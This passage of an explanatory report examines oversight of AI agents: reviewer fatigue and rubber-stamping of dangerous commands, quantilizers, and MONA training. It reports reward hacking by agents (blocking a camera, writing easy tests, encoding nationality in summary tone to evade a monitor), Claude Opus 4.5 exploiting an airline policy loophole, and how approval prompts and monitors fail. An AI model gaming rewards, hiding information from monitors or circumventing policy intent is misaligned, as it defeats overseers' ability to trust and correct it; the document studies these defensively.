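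A better rule can prevent false alarms, but someone has to know the organisation to recognise a benign trigger. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes a table, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the analysts couldn't switch the rule off.

When deviation-based control flags a harmless deviation, the alarm is usually a benign trigger, like the one for the configuration edit on the data job. To dismiss that alarm, the engineer has to know enough about the system to see that the edit is harmless.

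### Experiments with more and fewer false alarms

Data from a working security operations center can't separate the effects of false alarms from those of staffing or skill. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) varied only the share of alarms that were false. They recruited 52 volunteers at a US university, through computing courses, mailing lists and the IT security office, to act as junior analysts.

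Each participant judged 50 simulated alarms about "impossible travel", in which a user logs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time available, such as Seattle and Moscow within two hours. Many such alarms have an innocent explanation, such as a private network that makes a user appear to be elsewhere. Participants could consult a guide with travel times and advice, but nobody told them whether their answers were right. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false (86% false). Layman and Roden excluded one person who failed an attention check.

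| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Passed-on alarms that were true (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Alarms judged correctly (mean) | 75% | 76% |

The fall from 80% to 33% made the participants' output much less useful, but most of it came from the higher proportion of false alarms rather than from worse judgement. The medians imply that participants who saw equal numbers of true and false alarms passed on about 83% of the true ones and 21% of the false ones. At the same rates, someone who saw 7 true and 43 false alarms would pass on about 5.8 true and 8.9 false ones, so only 39% of the alarms passed on would be true.

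The extra time is better evidence of a burden. Participants who saw 86% false alarms took about 40% longer to review the same number of alarms. They may have struggled to learn what a true alarm looks like, or false alarms may take longer to judge. Layman and Roden did not compare the time participants spent on true and false alarms.

The experiment is a weak test of whether false alarms make people miss attacks. One group saw only seven true alarms, and each session lasted under an hour, whereas analysts do this work for years. Other experiments that Layman and Roden review suggest that the rarity of threats can affect how well people detect them. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found that people were worse at spotting malicious emails when these were rare, though the effect appeared only when 99% of the emails were harmless. Dutt and colleagues (2012) trained one group on alerts that were 52%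 threats and another on alerts that were 12% threats. When both groups then judged the same alerts, the first group caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms.

People also respond less often to alarms they believe are less reliable. In experiments by Bliss and others, operators who were told an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to it about that often. If that pattern held at the 0.09% precision in the earlier example, reviewers would act on fewer than one alarm in 1,000.

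### Alerts that nobody examines

Analysts who can't keep up may leave some alerts unexamined, but it is hard to say how many. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), from the security training company SANS Institute, puts the share at nearly half and cites SANS's 2025 SOC survey. But the survey report, Crowley's *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, contains no such figure. TandemTrace sponsored the 2026 paper, which uses TandemTrace's product as its example, and the survey's commercial sponsors included the software company Elastic.

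Figures from security vendors' surveys differ widely. Prophet Security surveyed 250 professionals and found that teams left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026). Vectra AI surveyed 1,450 people and put the share of "unaddressed" alerts at 63%, according to TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026). The vendors may have counted different things, and both sell products they say will help with the problem.

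The SANS surveys are better evidence that teams feel the strain. Lemon's *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (2025), whose sponsors included the security company Stamus Networks, reports that false positives remain the leading operational burden. In Crowley's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, whose sponsors included the security company Horizon3.ai, the most common top challenge was a lack of skilled staff, though only 14% of respondents chose it. Of the 444 respondents, 79% used AI tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined process.

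Skipping an alert does no harm if the trigger was benign, but the way analysts choose which alerts to skip can be dangerous. Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alerts, skim by severity, or rely too heavily on a tool's own score. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes how analysts may also add exclusions to a noisy rule. An attacker who triggers only low-severity alerts may then go unnoticed.

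### People who approve an agent's commands

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of how well people review Claude Code's permission prompts. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

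Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one misses, but these testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Adding the testers to the classifier would therefore have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

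Testers also refused less often as sessions went on, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits a decline in accuracy over a shift, which Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring as a sign of alert fatigue. But fatigue during the session can explain only part of the result, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving commands from other work, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened in a test environment.

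Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If the timing wasn't random, some of the decline could reflect differences between testers, because one who approves everything quickly may reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

The decline still matters for how many actions a control should flag. The share of harmful actions that a control stops is

share flagged × share of flagged harmful actions that the reviewer refuses.

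Suppose a strict control flags every harmful action but produces so many prompts that reviewers refuse only 5% of the harmful ones. If a looser control flags only 60% of harmful actions but reviewers refuse 17% of those, it stops about 10% of all harmful actions. Flagging fewer deviations could therefore make an organisation safer and save its reviewers time.

In the earlier calculation about the configuration edit with no recent backup, asking an engineer was the cheapest choice. If the engineer approved 86.4% of harmful edits, as the testers in the study did, asking would cost about $2,422, slightly more than letting the agent go ahead unchecked.

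### How far the study can be trusted

The testers weren't working on their own systems, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. An engineer who could lose a week's work might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so the bias could go either way. An engineer who receives one prompt about a failed job is also in a very different position from someone on their fiftieth prompt of the session.

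Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default, and it had a commercial reason to show that prompts work badly. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little unless we also know what share of harmless commands the classifier blocks. That share was 0.4% in Anthropic's March test, but that test used an earlier version of the classifier and different actions.

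Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and whether the user had explicitly asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions were closer to ordinary work than the experiment was, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier tasks. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

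Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. This can make sense if such changes are rare enough for the reviewer to give each one proper attention.

### What approval rates show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone can't show whether they read the prompts, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that many approve them without reading. If 0.2% of actions are harmful, as in the earlier example, a reviewer who refused every harmful action and no others would approve 99.8%. Users refuse 3%, far more than 0.2%, perhaps because they want the task done another way. The experiment is much better evidence of inattention because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

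Users treat plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it states what the agent intends to do and why. The rejection rate shows that many users are willing to disagree with the agent about its overall approach, but not that they would notice a dangerous plan, since they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

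For deviation-based control, this suggests asking people to review a proposed deviation as a whole. On the data job, the agent could read the log without approval and then propose to correct one line of the configuration and rerun the job. The engineer would make one decision instead of approving each command. The company would still need an effect limit in case the agent did something outside the plan, such as deleting the table.

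### Ranking alerts by risk

One way security teams reduce the burden of review is *risk-based alerting*, which scores alerts partly by what else has happened on the same machine or account. A crashing document reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one computer in one day could mean an attacker is stealing data.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested five signs that an alert is more likely to be true:

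- The rule that raised it has a high severity level.
- Many alerts affect the same machine or user within a short time.
- Those alerts come from several different rules.
- The type of alert is rare.
- The alerts come at irregular times, whereas automated routine tasks tend to run on a schedule.

They combined the five into one score and used it to rank the alerts in eight datasets, which came from one company network and four test environments. They measured the ranking by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random order scores 0.5.

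The combined score had a mean AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. It also varied less across the datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.09 compared with 0.21.

An AUROC can be turned into a workload. If an analyst reviews alerts from the top of the list, the expected number of false alerts ahead of a randomly chosen true one is

(1 − AUROC) × number of false alerts.

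With 10,000 false alerts, the number that come before a given true alert is on average 5,000 in random order, 2,800 when ranked by severity and 800 when ranked by the combined score. Some true alerts will be near the top of the list and others far down.

Ranking machines by their number of alerts can work well when an attack sets off many of them. In the November 2021 break-in, the server under attack produced 1,100 alerts in four hours, when the average machine produced 0.14, so it would have ranked at or near the top. Four of the 11 attacks in that study triggered no network alerts, so they would not have added to any machine's count.

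Uetz and colleagues tested the ranking without studying the people who would use it, so their results don't show that it reduces fatigue. They cite reports from SOCs that adopted the method, including one where the share of alerts that were true rose from 7% to 33%, but call this evidence anecdotal.

Some of the five signs would work better than others on an agent's actions. A novel solution is almost always rare, so ranking by rarity would put both the configuration edit and the table deletion near the top. A company that used this method for agents would therefore need to base the severity level on effects and give severity more weight than rarity.

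### Giving reviewers better information

Reviewers may also do better if a tool shows them what to look at. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant that points out the most relevant features of a network alert. With its guidance, participants classified 86.5% of alerts correctly, up from 65.4%, and their average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. Accuracy improved most on false positives, which nobody recognised without help and 54% recognised with it. But judging by the percentages, the study seems to have had only 13 participants, and a second version of the assistant did not improve accuracy.

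A language model can also do part of the investigation. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) had models search logs using a few prepared queries, summarise what they found and judge whether an alert was malicious. The models were significantly more accurate with this process than without it. The test used a single vague alert and logs from one web server, so it is only early evidence that this could work in a SOC.

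Reducing the number of alerts can also remove information that reviewers need. The supercomputing centre's monitor combines many scanning alerts from one attacker into a single summary, which leaves out the machines the attacker scanned. Yang, Chen and colleagues could identify a target in only 52% of the alerts from the later period. To identify the other targets, they had to search the full connection logs, which the centre keeps for only two years. If a company combines 40 prompts from an agent into one summary, it should keep a record of each action where a reviewer can find it.

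### How reviewing an agent differs from SOC work

SOC analysts and people who review agents both have to pick out rare harmful events among many harmless ones, and both need information that the alert doesn't contain. But analysts tend to pass on too many alarms. An engineer whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed said that most analysts are afraid not to report an alarm to the customer, and a participant in Layman and Roden's experiment passed on doubtful alarms so that no threat would go unnoticed. People who use coding agents instead tend to approve too many actions, probably because a refusal holds up their own work, whereas an analyst who passes on an alarm gives the work to someone else. In a SOC, false alarms therefore mainly waste time, but with agents they may also lead people to approve harmful actions.

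A company might reduce this problem by giving the review to someone who doesn't need the task finished. That person would have less reason to hurry but would also know less about the task, and might start refusing too much, as analysts do.

The source of the harm also differs. SOC analysts look for outsiders who choose when to attack and try to look normal. An agent's deviations usually come from work someone assigned it, so the reviewer can compare each action with the request. If the agent was asked to repair a sales report, editing the report's configuration makes sense, but sending the customer table to an outside address doesn't. This advantage is weaker when an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, because the agent may then be carrying out the attacker's plan.

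A reviewer can also ask the agent for an explanation, whereas analysts can't question an attacker and may have to ask several teams who installed a new tool. On the data job, the engineer could ask why the configuration needs to change, and the agent could point to the error in the log and the time of that afternoon's edit. The engineer could check both in a minute or two.

An agent can give a convincing reason even for a harmful action, so its answer is useful mainly because it helps the engineer decide what to check. If the agent said that nobody else used the customer table, the engineer would still need to ask the other teams before letting it delete anything.

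## What a restricted agent cannot find

A reviewer can approve only what the agent proposes, even if the reviewer judges every proposal correctly. Some restrictions make the agent unlikely to come up with an unfamiliar solution at all. Researchers have described two of these, quantilizers and a training method called MONA, precisely enough to show what the agent gives up.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed an agent called a *quantilizer* in a 2016 workshop paper. It starts from a trusted source of actions, such as the actions a company's engineers would take, and ranks them by how well it expects each to turn out. It then picks at random from the best fraction q. If q is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth. If q is 1, it copies the engineers, and as q approaches zero, it nearly always chooses the highest-ranked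 action an engineer might take. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), agents like this seem less likely to find extraordinary strategies, "thereby reducing both the benefits and the risks".

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the property that makes this exact. If the source takes action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability

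Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

The quantilizer gives zero probability to every action outside the best fraction q and divides the probabilities of the rest by q, so that they add up to 1 again. An action on the boundary gets somewhat less than D(a)/q.

The limit on harm follows directly. Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)·h(a).

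A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most ten times as much harm on average as the engineers would. This holds for every type of harm, including those nobody thought to forbid.

The same limit applies to good solutions. Suppose that when the data job fails, an engineer would correct the configuration line once in 1,000 times, and that the quantilizer ranks this correction highest. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the best 10% of what engineers would do. The correction makes up 0.1% of what they would do, so the quantilizer picks it once in 100 times.

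| q | Expected harm, compared with the engineers | Chance of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | At most 10 times | At most 1% |
| 0.01 | At most 100 times | At most 10% |
| 0.001 | At most 1,000 times | At most 100% |

A quantilizer needs a q of 0.002 or less to find the correction half the time, and at 0.002 the guarantee allows up to 500 times the engineers' average harm. The actual harm may be much lower, and it will be less than the engineers' if the quantilizer ranks harmful actions near the bottom. But the chance of finding the correction can't exceed the figures in the table, and it falls to zero if the quantilizer ranks the correction too low. If no engineer would ever make the correction, the quantilizer won't make it at any q.

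A quantilizer is still less restrictive than an allowlist built from the written procedure, which would never permit the correction.

### What the guarantee assumes

A guarantee of at most ten times the source's expected harm may be acceptable if that harm is tiny, but not if it is large. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking an apple at random from a large heap containing one rotten apple, which is safe even if nobody has inspected the apple picked. It leaves open how to estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept.

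The guarantee also depends on which way the ranking errs. Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the ranking may greatly overrate an action but can underrate it only by a limited amount. If the ranking might greatly underrate actions, either copying the source or always choosing the top-ranked action gives a better guarantee. This matters for novel solutions, because a ranking based on past repairs could easily underrate a repair unlike any of them.

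If an agent quantilizes each step of a task separately with q = 0.1, each step can become up to ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of ten steps can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely, which is too loose a limit to be useful. To keep the tenfold limit, the agent has to choose among complete plans, such as whole repairs, instead of single commands. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games.

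Carey tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. Each agent had a score that only roughly matched the real goal, along with recordings of people doing the task. Agents trained only to maximise the score exploited it. The hopping robot, which earned points for leaning forward, leaned until it fell over.

Quantilizers did better at the real goal than these agents on all three tasks. Compared with agents that simply imitated people, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. In these tests, staying close to human behaviour prevented the worst exploits but usually added little to what the people had already shown.

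Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation, because an agent needs about 100 proposals from a language model to get one in the best 1%. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that the improvement is small for that much computation, and that developers would probably get more from a bigger model trained for longer.

### MONA and the blocked camera

MONA changes what an agent learns to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

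r(s, a) + expected later rewards.

Under MONA it maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of the step's usefulness that ignores what it actually led to.

The aim is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not have wanted. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments. The simplest is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera that watches the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 points for each step that doesn't push a box in. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in.

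An agent can cheat by pushing one box in front of the camera, then pushing both boxes into the hole. Suppose the honest route takes five steps and the cheat takes 15. The honest route earns 1 − 4 × 0.01 = 0.96 points, and the cheat earns 2 − 13 × 0.01 = 1.87. Ordinary training therefore favours blocking the camera, because that step leads to a second point later. Under MONA, the second point doesn't count towards the step that blocked the camera. That step also gets little approval, since it doesn't help push a single box into the hole.

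Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports final results from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. The 91.5% isn't the chance that ordinary training produces an agent that cheats, since one of the three neural-network agents that Farquhar and colleagues trained in the ordinary way never learned to block the camera.

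Counting more future steps towards the agent's reward made the agent discover the cheat more often, but it also tended to improve performance. When the overseer's forecasts were poor, the agent needed to count more steps to do the task well.

### When the restriction makes an agent more useful

In another environment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA received a lower reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

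In this case the restriction made the model more useful, because the reward was a bad measure of success. A company that judges its repair agent only by whether the job completes has a similar problem, since deleting the shared table also makes the job complete. How much usefulness a restriction takes away therefore depends partly on how well the organisation can measure results. An unrestricted agent has an advantage if the measure is perfect, but some of its apparent advantage under a poor measure may come from cheating.

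### Judging the steps or judging the result

*Outcome supervision* rewards an agent for its results, while *process supervision* rewards it for individual steps. Process supervision alone doesn't prevent multi-step hacking, because in ordinary reinforcement learning the agent still learns to set up later rewards. It may therefore learn steps that look good but also secretly prepare a cheat.

This happened in the third environment, where a model assessed invented loan applications. The model first had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

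The ordinary model soon stopped mentioning nationality but still used it. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the decision then depended on that tone. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues then changed how the MONA model earned approval. A fixed copy of a model made the loan decision from each summary, and the summary's approval depended on whether that decision earned the reward. The model went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. MONA prevented the hack only while approval depended on whether a step looked useful before its results were known. Any method that uses results to decide approval gives the agent more freedom to find unexpected solutions, but also more opportunity to cheat.

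### Learned approval

In the camera environment, the approval calculation used perfect knowledge of the intended behaviour. Few companies will have anything like that. In March 2026, Heath replaced the calculation with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated the chance that a step belonged to intended behaviour, and another the chance that it belonged to a cheat. The agent's reward was the difference between the two.

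The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the agent with perfect approval. This is weak evidence that the training makes agents much less useful. Heath's best agent trained for 1,536 steps, whereas the original agents trained for about a million, so it may have done badly because it had hardly begun to learn. Most of Heath's results also come from a single run.

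The absence of cheating is just as hard to interpret because, as Heath warns, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Training several agents with learned approval and several with perfect approval, all for the same number of steps, would show how much of the gap comes from the approval. Longer training might close the gap or bring the cheating back.

### Can people approve work they don't understand?

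A common example of a good move that experts would have rejected is the 37th move the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because no overseer would have approved it in advance.

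Supporters of approval can reply that recognising a good step is easier than thinking of one. An engineer who would never have read the error log might still see that correcting the changed line makes sense once the agent points to it. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this: if the overseer scores each step by how well an expert would do from there, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the step with the best score, which the expert may not have picked. If the overseer could judge every step perfectly, the agent's behaviour would be optimal.

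The proof assumes that the overseer's scores are accurate, and this is what critics doubt for unfamiliar work. An overseer who doesn't understand a step may score it too low and lose a good solution, or be persuaded to score it too high. Farquhar and colleagues discuss several ways to get better scores:

- The overseer can ask whether the step would help them finish the task themselves. This is among the safest options, but it rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out.
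- The overseer can instead judge how useful the step will be if the agent carries on. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases.
- The agent can explain the step before the overseer scores it. This may make a good step easier to recognise, but it also rewards the agent for being convincing.
- The overseer can ask a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the result. In the loan example, though, traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet that the model would earn a high reward, without mentioning that it was cheating.

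Another option is to test the repair on a copy of the company's systems and judge only the result. This would allow a repair that the engineer doesn't understand, but the engineer has to know what to check. An engineer who checked only the sales figures would approve a repair that deleted the shared table.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method gives up very good strategies that are incomprehensible. In 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, except for work where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They thought the possible harms were still limited and that developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking.

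MONA may lose less on many business tasks than the Go example suggests, because it loses only the solutions that people can't recognise as good even after careful study. An allowlist also loses solutions that people would recognise as good, such as the configuration edit.

### A way around an airline's rule

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. One of the tests used to evaluate it, τ²-bench, simulates customers asking an airline's service agent for help. The airline's policy doesn't allow changes to flights booked in basic economy, its cheapest fare, so the agent was expected to refuse requests to change them.

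The policy let every passenger change cabin, and let passengers in higher cabins change flights, so Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls this solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and says the test marked it as a failure because nobody had anticipated it. The announcement also concedes that cleverly getting around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

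Anthropic's system card, a longer technical document about the same model, is more critical. It describes the upgrade as a loophole that conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. In some cases, the model considered moving the customer back to the cheaper cabin after changing the flights. The system card also reports a second loophole, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one with the dates the customer wanted.

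Whether the airline would object probably depends on the last step, the move back to basic economy. Suppose basic economy costs $200 and ordinary economy costs $280. A customer who upgrades and stays in economy pays the usual $80 more for the right to change flights. If the customer then moves back and gets the $80 refunded, the airline has given away a right that it normally sells. The policy's wording allowed the upgrade, but it doesn't specify which of these results the airline would accept.

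An allowlist of single actions would not have stopped the model, because changing cabin and changing an economy flight were both permitted. A detector that compared whole sequences with past cases might have flagged the combination, but it could not have determined whether the airline would want the result. Anthropic found a simpler remedy, which was to state in the policy that its purpose was to prevent any route to changing the flights. The model then stopped using the loopholes. The new wording works like an effect limit, since it rules out a result instead of a method.

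The case also shows how a test can hide novel solutions. In the system card's main results, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original airline test and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On Anthropic's corrected version, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The corrections also fixed other errors in the tasks and grading, so the loopholes explain only part of the difference. Still, a company relying on the original scores would have seen almost no benefit in the newer model.

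### Why a proof is easier to accept

Mathematicians can accept a result without approving of the way someone found it. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that no fifth power is the sum of four smaller ones. Two researchers, Lander and Parkin, disproved this in 1966 by having a computer search through possible combinations until it found

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Anyone can check this with a calculator, whether the numbers came from a deep theory, a blind search or a lucky guess.

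Most proofs are much longer, but if someone writes them in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. An agent could take a route that every specialist would have dismissed as hopeless, and if the proof passed, the specialists would have to accept the theorem once they had confirmed that the formal statement matched what they meant. That statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

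Requiring approval for each step in mathematics would therefore give up a lot and add little certainty about the answer. An overseer might reject a strange intermediate result that turns out to be essential, even though the proof checker would have caught any error. The airline has nothing like a proof checker. A program can confirm that each change to the booking followed the written rules, but only the airline can say whether those rules express what it wants.

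Even in mathematics, a correct answer does not show that the agent acted acceptably in finding it. An agent could break into another organisation's computers to get more processing power, then produce a valid proof that the checker would accept. Mathematicians can leave the reasoning entirely to the agent, but they still need effect limits on what it does while it works.

### How often a new method is worth having

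A novel solution can be valuable even in routine work, because once someone has found it, the company can write it down and use it many times. People who favour known procedures argue that brilliant moves and surprising proofs have little to do with such work, where a better method is rarely worth much. They may well be right about most individual tasks, but they are leaving out the value of reuse.

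Suppose that an unrestricted agent finds a novel solution on a share f of its tasks, that each solution saves g the first time, and that the company can reuse it on k later tasks with the same saving. The average gain per task is

f × g × (1 + k).

If f is one in 1,000 and g is $200, the gain is only $0.20 per task without reuse. If the company can reuse each solution 50 times, the gain rises to $10.20. The company can get most of this gain without lifting the restrictions on its working agents. It can let an agent experiment on a copy of its systems, have engineers check what it finds, and add the best repairs to the list of known procedures. This works less well for problems that occur only once, or that a copy can't reproduce.

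To estimate f, a company could take a random sample of tasks, including some it has never given to an agent, and run each twice on a copy of its systems, once with an agent that keeps to known procedures and once with an agent that chooses its own methods under the same effect limits. People who didn't know which agent had done the work would then judge the results and look for side effects. The company would need to count harmful deviations as well as novel solutions, and record how much each cost or saved.

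The sample would have to be large. If one task in 1,000 has a novel solution, a trial of 300 tasks has a 74% chance of finding none. With 3,000 tasks, the chance of finding at least one is about 95%, but one example would be a poor basis for estimating how much such solutions are usually worth. The company could learn more from a smaller trial by concentrating on tasks where the known procedure had failed, as long as it didn't treat the result as typical of all its work.

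An easier method is to try a random sample of the blocked actions on the copy. This would probably give too low a figure, because an agent that expects a refusal may stop proposing unfamiliar actions, and an agent trained with MONA may never learn to propose them. Whichever method the company uses, someone has to read the apparent failures, because an automatic grader with a fixed list of right answers would count a novel solution as a mistake, as happened in the airline test.

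## Whether the cost grows as agents become more capable

How often an agent finds a novel solution depends partly on its model. An agent with a weak model may be making a mistake when it departs from a written procedure, while one with a strong model may have found a better approach that the people who wrote it missed. A company that upgrades its model but keeps the same permitted procedures may therefore miss out on more useful solutions with each upgrade.

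The earlier comparison of harmful and useful deviations makes this claim exact. With d as the share of tasks on which the agent would deviate, s as the harmful share of those deviations, L as their average loss and b as the average gain from the rest, the net cost of the restriction per task is

d × [(1 − s)·b − s·L].

The claim is that the net cost grows as agents improve, even if the restriction stays the same, because s falls and b rises. This could be wrong because a better model may also do better within the procedure, which leaves less to gain from deviating. A more capable agent may also do more damage when it goes wrong, which raises L.

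### Coding agents since 2024

In 2024, a fixed sequence of steps could outperform an agent that chose its own steps using the same model. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) had a model find the code to change, write 40 candidate patches and generate tests to help choose one. The model did not choose the steps. With GPT-4o, Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 software issues in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, at an average of $0.70 per issue. SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own commands, fixed 55 with GPT-4o, at $2.53 per issue. The best commercial agent fixed 129.

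Some of the program's lead came from using tests to choose among many patches. When it chose by simple majority vote instead, it fixed 77. Xia and colleagues also blamed the models of the time, which became confused over 30 or 40 turns and built on their early mistakes. If that was the main problem, free-form agents should have improved as models did.

Agents have become more capable. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists scores for mini-SWE-agent, a minimal free-form loop, on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The loop resolved 9.0% of them with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 58.4% with OpenAI's o3 and 74.2% with Gemini 3 Pro. Since the loop stayed the same, nearly all of this difference must come from the models.

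To see what the surrounding software contributes, one has to hold the model constant. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, gives scores on the same benchmark for the minimal loop and for the more elaborate system that each model's developer used:

| Model | Minimal loop | Developer's system | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
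| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 |

The difference shrinks partly because the minimal loop leaves fewer issues unresolved when it uses a stronger model. The developer's system's gain was 23%, 22% and 18% of those unresolved issues, so it declined much less by this measure.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. It ran each of three models in three free-form systems on 642 tasks. The gap between the best and worst systems was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 points for Kimi K3, which both resolved at least 95% of the tasks. The gap was 7.5 points for Inkling, the weakest of the three models.

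These figures compare free-form agents with different amounts of help. They suggest that strong models no longer need a fixed sequence of steps to repair software, but they don't measure how much worse such a model would do if it had to follow one. The closest evidence is from *One Step at a Time*, in which capable models lost a little accuracy when code controlled the procedure.

Any single way of working will miss some solutions. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five agent designs, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. The best design solved 147, and the five together solved 184. Luck probably explains some of the extra 37, because five attempts tend to beat one even with the same design. For example, the fixed sequence generated 40 patches for each issue. At least one patch was correct for 126 issues, but the program picked a correct one for only 96.

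A direct test would give the same model increasingly tight instructions. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) recommends such a series of tests, ranging from an open request to a scripted pipeline. It notes that heavy scaffolding can improve performance while reducing autonomy, and that open tasks test whether an agent can discover a method, while scripted tasks test whether it can carry the method out. Repeating the series with each new model would show whether the performance gap between the open request and the scripted pipeline is growing.

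### Plans fixed before the work starts

Researchers have tested agents with and without security designs that restrict their plans, often on several models. One of the strictest designs is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program that contains every tool call the agent may make. A second model reads emails, web pages and other outside material but can't call tools. What it reads can determine which branch of the program runs, but can't add a step.

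On the data job, CaMeL would have to write the repair before reading the error log. It could correct the configuration line only if the first model had included a branch for configuration errors.

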